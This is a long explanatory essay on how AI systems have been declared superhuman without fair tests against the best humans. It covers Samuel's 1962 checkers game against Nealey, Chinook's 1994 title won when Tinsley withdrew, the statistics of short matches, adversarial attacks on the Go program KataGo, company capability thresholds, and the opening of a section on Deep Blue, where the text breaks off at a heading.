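# When AI Is Declared Superhuman by Default Rather Than by Demonstration

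## What "superhuman" means and how the label can be awarded without a test

In August 1994, the Associated Press reported that the computer program Chinook had become the world's number one checkers champion "by default" (*Machine Is King in Checkers Bout*, Roanoke Times). The reigning champion, Marion Tinsley, had fallen ill after six drawn games against Chinook and resigned his title.

In artificial intelligence (AI), a system is superhuman when it is better than the best available human at a stated task under stated conditions. People usually establish this by demonstration, with enough results against the best humans, under fair conditions, to make superiority much more likely than parity. But people have also declared machines superior when the opponent dropped out or was a retired champion, or when nobody held a contest. Such declarations, which rest on something other than a fair test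 against the best humans, are awards by default. Examples range from a checkers game in 1962 to AI companies' 2026 decisions about the safety of their own models.

A "superhuman" label awarded by default may well be correct. Either Chinook or Tinsley could have been the better player on the day Tinsley withdrew, but the match ended too early to show which. The label becomes a problem when a historian or forecaster treats the date it was awarded as the date machines overtook people.

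That mistake is easy to make when "superhuman" is used loosely. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls superhuman performance "a vague term". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes current models as superhuman in many respects. When defining its levels of intelligence, it raises the question of which humans to compare with but leaves the details out of scope.

### Four claims under one word

Sometimes "superhuman" means little more than that a machine holds a title. The governing body awards the title under its own rules, which cover what happens when a champion withdraws. Chinook was world champion under those rules, but its title is not evidence of how the seventh game would have gone.

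A stronger claim is that the machine beat one strong human. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an early superhuman system and describes it as having defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its next example is Watson, the IBM program that beat two of the strongest players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

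Other researchers at the same company had already classified both systems differently. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, set out five levels of performance and defined the top one, "Superhuman", as outperforming 100% of humans. They put the chess program Stockfish and the Go program AlphaZero at that level. Deep Blue is one level down, at "Exceptional", which requires only the 99th percentile of skilled adults, along with AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals at Go. Watson is two levels lower, at "Competent", where the bar is the median skilled adult. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate, and they don't specify whether they mean the quiz-playing version of Watson. The disagreement over Deep Blue is real despite these caveats. Deep Blue qualifies as superhuman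 if the standard is beating the champion, but the 1997 match is only a small piece of evidence that it was stronger than every human.

That second standard means that, over a long series of games, the machine would average more than half the points against the best human alive. This standard matters most for dating a milestone. Nobody observes it directly, so it has to be estimated statistically, and a few games give a poor estimate.

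The most demanding claim is that no human strategy can beat the machine. In checkers, a mathematical proof supports this claim. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and gave an explicit strategy that secures at least a draw against any opponent, with either colour. The paper distinguishes this from "super-human-strength" programs, which are very strong but can still lose. The proof alone doesn't show that the machine would outscore the best human, since a person who never erred would draw every game. It must be combined with evidence that people do err. Schaeffer and colleagues note that even Tinsley, who lost three games between 1950 and 1991, occasionally made losing oversights.

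In Go, a program's average and worst-case performance can be far apart. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opposing program entirely on games against fixed copies of KataGo, moving to stronger copies as its win rate rose. The opposing program could query KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first attack got KataGo to pass too early. The researchers fixed that weakness, trained again, and got a different attack, in which KataGo forms a large ring-shaped group of stones and fails to detect that the group is about to be captured.

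This second attack won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at a search setting of 4,096 "visits" (positions examined) per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. The attack also won 72% of games against the unpatched program, even at ten million visits per move. Yet the attacking program plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several top programs consistently without computer help.

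So KataGo was far better than any professional who played ordinary Go against it, but a person who knew the trick could beat it. Retraining has not removed this weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested a version of KataGo trained on adversarial positions, and a new ring attack won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits. After the developer added examples of that attack to the training data, the researchers found another that worked.

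*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) includes the stricter requirement in its definition, under which a superhuman system must outperform the human player in some games and never be outperformed. Applied to Go alone, this definition would probably exclude KataGo. The Go result also shows that the average outcome depends on what the human knows about the machine. Access to the machine's past games, or time to practise against it, is therefore part of the match conditions, along with the clock and the rules.

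### Routes to an award without a test

An award by default can come about in at least seven ways:

- Forfeit: the human champion begins a match, or is due to play one, and withdraws.
- Absent opponent: the best human never plays, and somebody declares the question settled anyway.
- Retired or weak opponent: the machine beats a person who is past their peak or was never among the best.
- Favourable match conditions: the rules, time limits, tools or information suit the machine.
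- Low human baseline: the human score used for comparison comes from people who are not the best at the task, or who had worse conditions.
- A test with a ceiling: the machine reaches the highest possible score, above which the test cannot separate it from the best humans.
- A threshold that cannot be ruled out: a company treats a model as having reached some level because its tests can no longer show otherwise.

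These routes weaken the evidence that a system is superhuman, but they don't show that it isn't. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of tests of language understanding, found no real evidence that the language models of its day were superhuman, which it attributed to flawed test data and unfair comparisons. It added that without properly run experiments, nobody could claim that the models were not superhuman either.

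### How much a short match can show

Chess has a standard way to turn results into an estimate of average superiority. An Elo rating, named after the Hungarian-American chess master Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength, and the gap between two ratings predicts the expected score between the players. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

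E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 80 points, 10^(−0.2) is about 0.63, so E is 1/1.63, or about 0.61. The stronger player should therefore score about 61 points in 100 games. The international chess federation uses a printed table, which lists the same 0.61 for gaps of 77 to 83 points (FIDE, 2023). FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to such tables. However, *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) mentions an earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments in which results did not follow the official probabilities.

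Now suppose a program is 80 points stronger than the champion and the two play six games, leaving out draws to keep the arithmetic simple. The program wins the match about 57% of the time, ties it 27% and loses it 16%. If the two were equally strong, the program would still win the match 34% of the time. A match victory is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely with an 80-point advantage as with none, so it falls far short of demonstrating that the program is stronger.

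The table shows roughly how many games it takes. The last column gives the number of games at which the expected score is two standard errors above an even result, again assuming no draws.

| Rating gap | Expected score | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | about 1,200 |
| 80 | 0.61 | about 80 |
| 200 | 0.76 | about 15 |
| 400 | 0.91 | about 6 |

Draws reduce the noise. If half the games are drawn, detecting an 80-point gap takes about 40 games instead of 80, which is still several times the length of a six-game match. A short match can reveal a large advantage but not a slight one. If machines improve gradually, their advantage is slight when they first overtake the best humans, which makes that moment the hardest for a short match to detect.

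When the gap between a program and the best humans is wide, the program is clearly superhuman, but its advantage can still be stated too precisely. To show how far chess programs have come since Deep Blue, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares a 2024 program's rating of 3643 with the highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and derives a 98.8% "expected win rate". The formula does give 0.988 for a gap of 761 points, but that is an expected score, which counts draws as half a win. The two ratings also come from separate pools, one of programs playing programs and the other of people playing people, and Elo ratings are comparable only within a pool. Even if the program's rating were 300 points too high on the human scale, its expected score would still be about 0.93.

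A chess player can win a world title because the opponent withdraws, but the withdrawal changes neither player's rating. FIDE does not count unplayed games toward ratings, whether the cause is a forfeit or anything else. A new player needs at least five games against rated opponents to receive a rating, and a match in which one side is unrated does not count.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

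The same difficulties now affect decisions with higher stakes than a checkers title, including those based on dangerous-capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which a company or a law requires stronger safeguards, and they typically cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, nine of which used such thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

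Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Many thresholds compare AI with people. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes a common concern that AI could automate AI research "at an expert-human level". The coding-AI company Magic writes of "expert-level guidance" on biological weapons. These phrases don't specify which expert is meant, what tools and how much time the expert has, or whether the model must match the expert once or on average.

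*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) says that people and machines should have the same instructions, response format and tools. Recruiting a proper comparison group is hard, and according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), AI researchers often use whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers. Even with a random sample, researchers learn little about the best humans. If they test 99 people chosen at random from a million practitioners, then on average 1% of the whole group, or 10,000 people, are better than the best person tested. A model that beats all 99 is very good but may still be well short of superhuman. Burnell and colleagues add that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is difficult to quantify.

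Other thresholds compare people who use the model with people who don't. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help, relative to the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A small advantage is even harder to detect in this kind of comparison than in a short chess match. Suppose 50% of the unaided group and 61% of the aided group complete a laboratory task, the same 11-point edge as in the chess example. Each group would need about 160 people for that difference to reach two standard errors.

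An undersized trial is also more serious here than in a game, where it may only give a title to the wrong player. A company that wrongly concludes its model is below a threshold may release it without the safeguards it needs. Companies therefore look for a rule-out, which is evidence strong enough to conclude that a model has not reached the threshold. When they can't get one, they may treat the model as if it had reached the threshold. This is called a precautionary classification, and OpenAI made one in 2026 when it said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

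## Samuel's checkers program, 1962: a weak opponent billed as a master

In 1962 a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, won a single game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. IBM presented Nealey as one of the best players in the United States, though he was never among them. According to *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996), the press misrepresented the win's significance, and people came to believe that computers were better than all humans at checkers. The program soon lost to top players.

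### The program and its showcase game

Samuel's program chose its moves by looking ahead. It worked through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and its answers to those replies, and gave a score to each position where it stopped. It then picked the move with the best outcome, assuming that the opponent would also choose well. The score was a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

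Each f measures a feature of the position, such as how many squares a player's pieces can move to, and each w is the weight of that feature. Samuel supplied the features, and the program adjusted the weights as it gained experience. It also stored positions it had analysed, which let it look further ahead when they came up again.

Samuel's claim for this method was modest. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who programmed it after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. Samuel later described himself as "not a very good checker player". According to *How Checkers Was Solved*, an article in *The Atlantic*, members of a company chess and checkers club trounced the machine in May 1958, to the delight of the local newspaper.

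The program was also good publicity. IBM showed it on television in February 1956, and the company's president, Thomas Watson, correctly predicted that a demonstration for shareholders would raise the stock price by 15 points.

In 1961 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman were assembling *Computers and Thought*, the first anthology of AI research, and asked Samuel for a paper with the program's best game as an appendix. Samuel took the opportunity to challenge a strong player, which led to the Nealey game. A best game is a poor measure of strength, because even a much weaker player wins sometimes. A program that won only a quarter of its games against some opponent would still have an 82% chance of winning at least one of six games.

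### Nealey's record

IBM's *Research News* called Nealey "a former Connecticut checkers champion, and one of the nation's foremost players". Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team that built Chinook, checked this description against Nealey's tournament record in his 1997 book *One Jump Ahead*, in a passage reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, four years after the game, and the title would not have put him among the country's best, since no recognised master had ever won it. He did not play in the US championship or any other premier event, and his reputation apparently came from beating local players. Nealey advertised himself as a master, but Schaeffer and Lake write that the highest level he reached was the class below.

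Nealey's reputation kept growing anyway. McCarthy and Feigenbaum's 1990 obituary of Samuel, *Arthur Samuel*, described him as the reigning state champion, "ranked number four in the nation". Feigenbaum was one of the two editors who had asked for the game. The obituary gives no source for the ranking, which is hard to reconcile with Nealey's absence from the national championship. Nealey did win a state title in 1966, which may explain the other claim, since anyone who looked him up later would have found it. The IEEE Computer Society's profile of Samuel contains the same two claims. IBM has become more careful, and its *The games that helped AI evolve* calls Nealey a "self-described" master and the program's later record against people "mixed".

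### Two missed draws

The game was also less impressive than its reputation. Nealey wrote afterwards that all the play before his sixteenth move was already in print, except where he had left the known lines to try to upset the computer's timing. His sixteenth move was original and lost him the game.

In checkers, a piece that reaches the far row becomes a king and can then move backwards as well as forwards, so players keep some pieces on their own back row to guard it. On move 16 Nealey moved his last guard away, and three moves later the program had a king. Schaeffer analyzed the game in the 1990s with Chinook, which rated the position before Nealey's move a draw and found only one other move that would have kept it that way. Chinook found a forced win for the program by searching just 11 ply (single moves by either side). Schaeffer thought this mistake alone showed that Nealey was not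 a leading player. Schaeffer and Lake suggest that he may not have been taking the program seriously. Either way, the result is weak evidence of how the program would have done against a strong player who was trying.

The program then gave up a winning position on move 25 by weakening its own back row, which gave Nealey a chance to get a king and draw. Samuel's published notes call this move "le coup de maître", the masterstroke, and declare the win certain. Nealey could have drawn by first moving a piece to the edge of the board and then making his king, though reversing the order would have lost. He didn't find these moves and conceded after the program's 27th move.

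This second mistake is easier to forgive, since the drawing move looks strange. Nobody seems to have noticed it until Schaeffer's book, 35 years after the game. Nealey praised the machine for "a perfect ending without one misstep" and wrote that no person had given him such competition in an endgame since 1954. So the game's reputation for quality came partly from Nealey and Samuel, neither of whom played well enough to see that the program had blundered.

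### The rematch and the world championship players

Nealey played the program again the following year, in six simultaneous games by mail. He played at home on a checkerboard, identifying the pieces largely by touch, and typed his moves on postcards to IBM's research centre. The match lasted more than five months, although Nealey averaged only about three minutes per move and the computer about one. Nealey won one game and drew the other five.

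Schaeffer and Lake overstate this by calling it a decisive victory. Nealey won by 3.5 to 2.5, counting draws as half a point. Adding the 1962 game makes the score 3.5 each. Seven games are too few to establish that the two were equally strong, but the program probably played at about the level of someone just below master. That was a fine result for a learning program in the early 1960s, but it was far from superhuman.

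Samuel's program faced a much harder test when IBM sponsored the world championship match between the defending champion, Walter Hellman of the United States, and Derek Oldbury of England. IBM gave its support on the condition that both men play the program. Each played it four times, and it lost all eight games.

Schaeffer's book dates these games to 1966, but Schaeffer and Lake give 1965, as does Samuel in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967). Samuel was writing soonest after the event, so 1965 is probably right. He also reports that Hellman, who won four games by mail, drew a fifth played hurriedly across the board. The later accounts leave out this draw, which was apparently in addition to the eight losses.

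Eight straight losses are far stronger evidence than one win. If we ignore draws, a player equal to the opponent wins any single game half the time but loses eight in a row only once in 256 attempts. Even a player rated 200 Elo points lower would lose all eight only about one time in nine. So several years after the program had supposedly passed the best humans, it was probably far behind them.

In his 1967 paper, Samuel described the program as "still unable to outplay checker masters" and added that K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, had recently beaten it twice. He also noticed that the masters who beat it had all asked searching questions about how it worked, while good players who failed to win were usually in awe of it and made little attempt to understand it. His observation was informal, but it fits later experience with the Go program KataGo, which people could beat once they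 knew its weakness.

### What Samuel achieved

Samuel didn't need a famous opponent to show that his program was learning. In the 1967 paper he measured how often it agreed with moves recommended in checkers books. For a large set of positions, he counted the available moves that the program rated below the book's choice (L) and those it rated equal or higher (H), and calculated

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

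A value of 1 would mean that the program always put the book move first. With the older weighted-sum method, C levelled off at 0.26 after about 50,000 book moves. A newer method used "signature tables", which hold learned values for combinations of features instead of adding up each feature separately. It reached 0.48 after about 175,000 book moves. During this test the program looked only one ply ahead, except when captures were pending, so the improvement came from better judgement of positions rather than deeper search. Agreement with a book is not the same as winning games, but it was a repeatable measure of learning that did not depend on the opponent.

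McCarthy and Feigenbaum wrote in 1990 that researchers were still proposing learning methods less sophisticated than Samuel's from the 1950s. They also wrote that his checkers work influenced the logical instructions of early IBM computers, which other designers quickly copied. IBM credits Samuel with coining the term "machine learning".

Samuel himself did not overrate the program. Schaeffer and Lake cite private letters in which he apologised for the problems caused by the belief that checkers was "solved". He also admitted that he did not know how to make his program good enough to compete with the world champion.

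### The belief that checkers was solved

Schaeffer and Lake distinguish three ways of solving a game. A game is publicly solved when the media create the impression that it has been solved, as happened with checkers in the 1960s. It is practically solved when a program is better than all humans, and provably solved when there is a mathematical proof, which for checkers came in 2007.

The false impression was still spreading in the 1970s. In 1975 a writer in *Science News* stated that computers could play checkers by looking all the way to the end of the game. At the time of the Nealey rematch, Samuel's program looked at most twenty moves ahead, and the 1962 game had lasted 53, counting both sides. *Horizon* said in 1978 that computers had "long since been unbeatable" at checkers, and *Omni* made a similar claim a year later. Richard Restak's 1979 book *The Brain: The Last Frontier* said that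 an improved model of Samuel's program was "virtually unbeatable" and was defeating champions "foolhardy enough" to challenge it.

There was no such program. Schaeffer and Lake credit a Duke University team with the first program able to beat masters, developed in the late 1970s. In May 1977 it won a game against the grandmaster Elbert Lowder but lost their friendly match, with one win, two losses and two draws. The team accepted a $5,000 challenge match against Tinsley but then decided not to play. So one of the strongest checkers programs had just lost to a grandmaster when *Horizon* and *Omni* described computers as unbeatable.

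Schaeffer's collection of false claims also includes a forecast. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman wrote that it seemed "safe to predict" that checkers would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years. Bellman did not claim that anyone had already solved it, but his prediction was still 32 years too early.

The belief set back research on checkers. According to the University of Alberta, researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years. Schaeffer and Lake blame the single win against Nealey for this. That is probably too simple, because AI researchers were already working on chess before 1962. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, for example, had published a paper on chess programs in 1958. Researchers might well have focused mostly on chess even if Nealey had found his draw.

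A conversation in 1992 is more direct evidence that the belief reached people who decided on funding. At a conference, Schaeffer met a member of Canada's main funding agency for scientific research, which the year before had rejected his application to study AI using checkers. When Schaeffer asked why, the answer began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" One remark, as remembered by the disappointed applicant, can't establish why the agency refused the money. But the premise was wrong, since Tinsley beat Chinook in a match for the world title that year.

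## Chinook, 1994: a world title won by forfeit

In 1989 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook, a program meant to beat the human world checkers champion. It won a world title in 1994 when its opponent, Marion Tinsley, resigned because of illness after six drawn games. By then Chinook was probably at least as good as any player except Tinsley, but it is still unknown whether it was better than him.

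### Tinsley and the program

Tinsley taught mathematics at universities in Tallahassee, Florida, and was a lay preacher. He won the world championship in 1955, retired in 1958, came back in 1970 and was champion again by 1975. According to *Marion Tinsley* (Schaeffer, 1996), Tinsley finished alone in first place in every tournament he entered after 1950 except his last. Counts of his losses before 1992 vary. *Checkers Is Solved* gives three, Schaeffer's figures imply five, and figures from Silicon Graphics (1994), the computer company that sponsored his matches with Chinook, imply seven. By any of these counts, he usually went years between losses.

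Like Samuel's program, Chinook looked ahead and scored the positions it reached, but it had more stored knowledge and far more computing power. At the start of a game it could follow an opening book, a collection of known good moves. After that it searched to a depth of about 20 ply, going further along important lines and skipping branches that could not affect its choice. Its score was again a weighted sum of features, about two dozen of them, but the developers set the weights by hand. On this scale, one extra piece was worth 100 points. When few enough pieces remained, Chinook used endgame databases instead of estimates. These listed whether each position was a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play. In the 1994 version, the databases covered every position with up to seven pieces, and those with four pieces on each side.

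Tinsley could still judge some positions better than Chinook. They played a 14-game exhibition match in 1990. When Schaeffer made Chinook's tenth move in the tenth game, Tinsley immediately told him he would regret it. Chinook rated its own position as better, but it lost. Schaeffer writes that the program would have had to search 60 moves ahead to find that the move was a mistake. The other 13 games were draws.

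### A separate title for man against machine

Chinook qualified for a title match in the ordinary way, by coming second to Tinsley in the 1990 US championship. The American Checker Federation and the English Draughts Association then refused to sanction the match because they had decided that computers were ineligible.

Tinsley wanted to play Chinook because it took risks, whereas most people were so afraid of losing to him that they played only for draws. He said playing it made him feel young again, so he resigned his championship and signed a contract to play the program. He probably resigned in 1991, although Schaeffer's memorial gives 1992. Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* dates the contract to October 1991, and the mathematician James Propp, who watched the 1994 match, also gives 1991 in *Chinook*.

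The federations passed the human championship to the English champion, Derek Oldbury, and named Tinsley "World Champion Emeritus". They also created the Man-Machine World Championship so that they could take part in the match. Deseret News' *Champion vs Machine in Checkers* described the new title as a compromise to appease people who didn't think a computer should compete for the world championship.

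Chinook won this new Man-Machine title in 1994. The human championship remained separate, although Guinness later recognised Chinook as the first computer to win a human championship, according to the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones*. Guinness's description is imprecise, but the Man-Machine title was arguably harder to win, because it meant facing Tinsley, whom almost everyone considered the best player alive.

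### London, 1992

The first Man-Machine match took place in London in August 1992. Tinsley won four games and Chinook two, with 33 draws. Schaeffer was pleased with the score because he had publicly predicted a 4–0 or 5–1 defeat and privately feared worse.

The first match for the title also included a forfeit, by Chinook, which gave Tinsley one of his four wins. Chinook was leading by two wins to one when it stopped responding in game 18, in a position that was a known draw. Tinsley and the organisers agreed that it could continue on a backup machine, but Schaeffer's team decided that the sporting thing was to resign the game.

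One of the draws also came from a software crash rather than from play. In game 11, the software that displayed the board to the audience crashed, which crashed Chinook too. The backup machine chose a different move from the one Chinook had been about to play, and nobody knew which should count. The two sides agreed to call both that game and the next one draws.

Tinsley faced other difficulties. He told Sports Illustrated (*A Checkered Career*, 1992) that gruelling games and jet lag had kept him awake and left him exhausted in the first week. After he got home, he was also hospitalized with phlebitis, an inflammation of the veins. The team also changed the program during the match, adding new checkers knowledge before game 13 and altering its style of play several times near the end, when Chinook was a game behind and needed to take risks. In game 39 it avoided a line that led to a draw,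 and lost.

Schaeffer concluded that there was "no doubt that the better player won". He had watched every game and may well have been right, but the score is weak evidence. If two equal players have six decisive games, one or the other will win at least four about 69% of the time.

### Boston, August 1994

For the rematch, the team had a much faster computer and an opening book 12 times larger. Much of the book came from Martin Bryant, author of the rival program Colossus, in exchange for some of Chinook's endgame databases. The team also prepared "cooks", new opening moves meant to surprise an opponent.

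The team hid these improvements in tournaments before the match by disabling the cooks and making the program pause even when playing from its book, so that nobody could tell how large the book was. Tinsley could learn little from Chinook's older games, while the team had used the program to analyse his. This was not cheating, since human champions also hide their preparation, but it gave Chinook an information advantage. Chinook also didn't get tired, and Propp notes that the four games in a normal championship day could take ten hours. Schaeffer promised not to drag out drawn games just to wear Tinsley down.

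**Monday, 15 August.** The match was to last 30 games, according to Silicon Graphics and *Silicon Graphics World Checkers Championship* (Lake, 1994), an online post that a member of the team wrote that evening. In championship checkers, the players draw the first three moves by lot and play each opening twice, swapping sides. The first opening slightly favoured White. Tinsley played White in game 1, which was a quiet draw.

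In game 2 Chinook had White, and Tinsley nearly lost. He said afterwards that he had examined every move but one and found that they all lost. The remaining move looked bad too, but he put his faith in God and played it. It was the only move that saved the draw. Chinook's analysis had already shown that the position was drawn with correct play, but a weaker player would probably have gone wrong.

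All four games on Tuesday, 16 August, were draws. According to Propp, Chinook never rated Tinsley's position as the better one in the first six games, and Tinsley agreed that the machine had played flawlessly. But Tinsley seemed listless and often forgot to press his clock after moving, which gave the program extra time to search. He wasn't used to playing with a clock, but he may also have been ill already, in which case even the six completed games did not test him at his best.

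On Wednesday, 17 August, a minute before game 7, Tinsley said he had slept badly and wanted to see a doctor. He had had abdominal pains during the night, and he suggested that Don Lafferty, his friend and protégé, finish the match for him. The organisers cancelled the day's play. Hospital tests found nothing alarming, and Tinsley said he would play the next day.

On Thursday, 18 August, after another night of pain, Tinsley said, "I resign the match and the title to Chinook", Schaeffer (2019) recalls in *World Checkers Champion*. The others tried to persuade him to postpone the match instead, but he refused. The organiser, Mind Sport Promotions, followed its rules and declared Chinook the Man-Machine World Champion.

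Tinsley went into hospital for more tests on Friday, and doctors diagnosed cancer the following Tuesday. *How Checkers Was Solved* reports that an X-ray revealed a lump on his pancreas before he withdrew. But Propp and the University of Alberta's *Chinook vs. Tinsley* both report that he resigned before he knew what was wrong.

Tech Monitor, a trade publication, wrongly reported that Tinsley had decided at the last minute not to play, having apparently found the improved program "a little daunting", and was "pleading ill health". Tinsley had played six games before resigning, and his illness killed him the following April. On the day he resigned, Deseret News quoted Schaeffer as saying that in games "we're now on the threshold of demonstrating that machines are superior to humans", but the six games were all draws and did not demonstrate that superiority.

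### The evidence apart from the forfeit

Chinook played many other strong opponents, and its results against them are better evidence of its strength than the title is. The table lists its main matches against the three best-known opponents.

| Date | Opponent | Chinook wins | Chinook losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1990, US championship | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1990, exhibition | Tinsley | 0 | 1 | 13 |
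| August 1992, London | Tinsley | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| April 1994, test match | Oldbury | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| July 1994, practice match | Lafferty | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| August 1994, US championship | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| August 1994, Boston | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| August 1994, Boston | Lafferty | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| January 1995, Mississippi | Lafferty | 1 | 0 | 31 |

Oldbury was the official human champion when Chinook beat him, and the two sides kept the score secret until after the Tinsley match. In all three of its wins, Chinook had announced that the game was a draw, then picked the drawing moves that were hardest for Oldbury to meet until he made a mistake. The result is impressive, though Oldbury died that July and may not have been at his best either.

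Lafferty, whom Schaeffer's team considered the second-best human player, flew to Boston to challenge for the title Tinsley had just given up. Schaeffer worried that 20 games would be too few to reveal a small advantage. He proposed only lopsided openings, which produce fewer draws, but Lafferty refused and played cautiously throughout.

Chinook lost game 8, its first defeat in 149 games, five days after becoming champion. Propp attributes the loss to hardware trouble, which forced the team to use a slower backup computer that couldn't look as far ahead. The developers later blamed a programming error, an "and" that should have been an "or", introduced while they were fixing a different bug. Chinook won game 10 with a surprise line of play prepared for Tinsley, and the match ended in a tie, which was enough for Chinook to keep the title.

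The January 1995 rematch was a clear victory for Chinook, by 16.5 points to 15.5 in the University of Alberta's *Man vs. Machine World Championship*. But the result depended on one decisive game, which an equal player would have had an even chance of winning. The team had considered making the program more aggressive but decided that avoiding a loss was more important. Chinook scored 35.5 of 70 points (51%) across the three Lafferty matches in the table.

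This doesn't mean Lafferty was as good as Chinook. A perfect player cannot beat someone who makes no losing mistakes, and Lafferty made very few. When strong players draw nearly all their games, a large difference in their understanding of the game may hardly affect the score.

Chinook's results against a wider field were better. In 1994 and 1995 it lost only one of 152 games against masters and grandmasters, compared with seven of 99 tournament and match games in 1992. Against Ron King, the next-highest-rated player, it had won seven games, drawn nine and lost none. An equal player would have a 1 in 128 chance of winning all seven decisive games, so this is good evidence that Chinook was better. But King's risky style may have exaggerated the difference, since he usually lost several games per tournament.

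The American Checker Federation also rated Chinook first, at 2712, with King second at 2632. Chinook's expected score at that gap is 61%, which fits its games against King reasonably well. Lafferty was rated 87 points below Chinook, so Chinook's expected score against him was about 62%, but it scored 51%. Chinook probably earned much of its rating by beating players who made more mistakes.

We cannot tell from these figures whether Chinook was stronger than Tinsley. Tinsley was not on the federation's list of the top four, so their ratings cannot be compared. Chinook's loss rate was one in 152, and Tinsley's was about the same. By Propp's count, he had lost nine of more than a thousand tournament games. There is also little reason to think that age had weakened him. He was 67, but Schaeffer writes that knowledgeable players considered him as good in 1994 as in 1950 or 1970.

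Chinook's developers wrote in 1996 that they thought the record showed the 1994 program was better than King or Lafferty, but that the events in Boston had not settled whether it was better than Tinsley. Eleven years later, *Checkers Is Solved* still described that question as unanswered.

Even the full 30 games might not have shown which player was better. Tinsley and Chinook drew 60 of the 67 games in the table, so a 30-game match would have produced about three decisive games. If Chinook won two of every three decisive games on average, it would need about 360 games in total for its lead to reach two standard errors.

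In January 1995 Tinsley said he felt well and wanted a rematch that summer to regain his title, but he relapsed within a week and died on 3 April.

### Retirement and the 2007 proof

Chinook played its last tournament, the US championship, in 1996. *Project Milestones* says it finished "miles ahead" of the strongest human players. The University of Alberta says the team retired the program because it was by then clearly much stronger than any human. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reports that Chinook soundly beat the top human player in 1996.

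This is a better basis for calling Chinook superhuman than the forfeit, but the best available human was no longer Tinsley. If Tinsley was still slightly better than Chinook in 1994, the program could have become superhuman when he died, without improving. It did improve between 1994 and 1996, when the team completed its eight-piece databases, but nobody can now test whether it improved enough to beat him.

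Schaeffer then tried to settle the matter by solving the game. He said in *How Checkers Was Solved* that he wanted to get rid of "the ghost of Marion Tinsley", because people kept telling him that Tinsley was perfect and that Chinook could never have beaten him. His team's first attempt failed in 1997, and they put the project on hold until computers had improved. Computing the eight-piece databases had taken them seven years the first time, but took only a month in 2001.

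To build the proof, the team worked backwards from final positions and found the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forwards from the start until the lines that mattered reached these solved positions. They had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings, because the rest were duplicates or could not change the answer. They finished in April 2007 with a strategy that cannot lose from the normal starting position.

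The 1994 program didn't have this strategy. Its databases were far smaller, and its loss to Lafferty shows that it could still make losing mistakes.

The proof also doesn't cover every game that the two might have played in Boston. Championship games begin from openings chosen by lot, and a strategy that is safe from the normal start isn't guaranteed to be safe from openings outside the proof. The team solved some openings separately, starting with the White Doctor, which they showed in 2005 to be a draw. Game 39 in London had begun with that opening, so Chinook lost the last game of that match from a position it could have drawn with perfect play.

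The proof does not always show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake, as *Checkers Is Solved* notes, but Chinook's ordinary search would often have found the win.

Schaeffer has since become more confident. "Yes, we would have beaten Tinsley because he was only almost perfect", he said in *How Checkers Was Solved*, adding that his program is perfect. That is a reasonable argument about the 2007 program, given enough games. But in 1994 both players were only almost perfect, so we can't use the argument to determine which of them would have made the first losing mistake.

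## Deep Blue, 1997: one short match and no rematch

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 in New York. It was the first time a machine had beaten a reigning champion in a match at normal tournament time limits. Unlike Chinook's match with Tinsley in Boston, this one was played to the end. But it lasted only six games, and IBM then turned down a rematch. The result is good evidence that Deep Blue could compete with Kasparov, but not that it was stronger.

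### The machine and the first match

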